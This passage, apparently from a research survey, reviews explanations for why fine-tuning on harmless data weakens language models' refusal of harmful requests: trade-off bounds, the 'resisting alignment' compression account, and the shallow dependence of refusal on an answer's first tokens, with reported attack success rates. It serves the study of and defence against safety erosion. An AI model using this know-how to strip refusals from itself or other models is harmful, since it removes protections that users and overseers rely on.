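Another explanation is that fine-tuning damages safety when its data resemble the safety data but call for different answers. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derive limits based on this conflict for two ways of protecting safety.

In the first, the developer mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data and gives them weight λ. The capability gap is how much worse the model fits the task than a model that fits it perfectly. Its upper bound is

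$$\lambda \sum_{x} \hat{D}(x)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\hat{\mu}(x) \,\|\, \mu_f(x)\big).$$

The sum covers only prompts $x$ that occur in both datasets. $\hat{D}(x)$ is the prompt's share of the safety data, and the KL divergence measures how much the safety answer $\hat{\mu}(x)$ differs from the task answer $\mu_f(x)$. If λ is 0.5 and the only shared prompt makes up 1% of the safety data and has a divergence of 3, the bound is 0.015. A larger λ tightens the safety guarantee but loosens the capability guarantee. The safety guarantee weakens if the developer's safety examples differ from those in the original training.

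If the two datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero, so safety would not reduce capability. This result assumes that one set of weights can give the right answer to every prompt in both datasets. That leaves out entanglement, in which learning to answer one prompt changes the answers to others. The theorem therefore can't explain why fine-tuning on 100 harmless requests weakens refusal of harmful requests that aren't in the data.

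In the second approach, the developer keeps the weights within a distance $\epsilon$ of the safe model. The safety loss then rises by at most $L\epsilon$, where $L$ is the steepest rate at which the safety loss changes nearby. Where the safety loss is flatter, the model can learn more for the same risk, which is consistent with the better results from LoRA. The results for both approaches are upper limits on damage, so they show when a developer can avoid a large trade-off, but not that a trade-off must occur.

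Chen and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B by training it on Orca, a general instruction dataset, and defined safety as how well the model still fitted Orca's answers after further fine-tuning, so their experiments don't measure refusal. Fine-tuning on code, whose prompts look little like Orca's, gave the smallest capability gap, as the theorem predicts. Keeping the weights close to the starting model preserved the fit to Orca but limited what the model could learn.

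The harmfulness scores from Springer and colleagues suggest that similarity between datasets is not enough to predict how much fine-tuning weakens refusal. Among the three benign datasets, GSM8K weakened refusal the most in Qwen3-1.7B, but with full fine-tuning it weakened refusal the least in Llama-3.2-3B. The data were the same, so the difference must come from the models or their training settings.

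In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) look instead at how much data each behaviour came from. They model training as compression, in which a network with limited capacity encodes all of its datasets together and favours the large ones. In their theorem, a small amount of new data worsens the fit to each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data worsens 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches further. They also report that the tendency to return to pretraining behaviour increases with model size and the amount of pretraining data, so larger models might not be more robust.

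This would explain why knowledge from pretraining outlasts refusal. But the theorem assumes the model learns all the datasets together, while real models are trained on safety data late. The theorem also implies that anything a model learns from a small dataset should be fragile.

In a control experiment by Guo and colleagues, training Qwen on news articles raised its score on questions about them from 32.1 to 39.4. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then lowered it to 37.9, removing about a fifth of the gain. The same Alpaca examples more than erased the gain from extra safety training on HEx-PHI. Unless the news data were much larger than the safety data, dataset size alone doesn't explain the difference.

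### The first words of an answer

Refusal may also be easier to lose because it depends heavily on how an answer begins. Suppose that refusal tokens lead compliance tokens by 1 to 3 logits on harmful requests, while correct answers to test questions lead wrong ones by 0 to 20, spread evenly. If fine-tuning reduces every lead by 4, the model stops refusing but gets only a fifth of the questions wrong, even though the damage inside the model is the same for both. Benign data would also tend to push the model toward answering all harmful requests, because every example shows it answering, whereas no single push would make it choose the wrong option on every science question.

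Gradient sizes fit this explanation. When *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on database queries and dialogue summaries, the gradients were largest at the first few tokens of the answer, where a refusal normally begins. Chat models often open with a phrase such as "Sure, here is", but the training examples began with the answer itself, so those tokens needed the most correction.

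In other datasets too, safety loss seems to depend on which tokens the training emphasises. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, note that ordinary supervised fine-tuning gives every token equal weight, so on a set of legal questions, citations received 81% of the total weight and the answers only 5%. Dividing the weight differently between types of token changed how much safety the model lost, even when its accuracy on the task stayed the same. Some of the safety loss must therefore come from how the model learns a task, and a developer could avoid that part without giving up accuracy.

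Guo and colleagues tested the role of the opening words by making the fine-tuned Llama models begin every answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. Attack success fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version trained with 10,000 safety examples, but only from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version trained with 256. The second version therefore still gave a harmful answer after the apology for about a third of the harmful requests.
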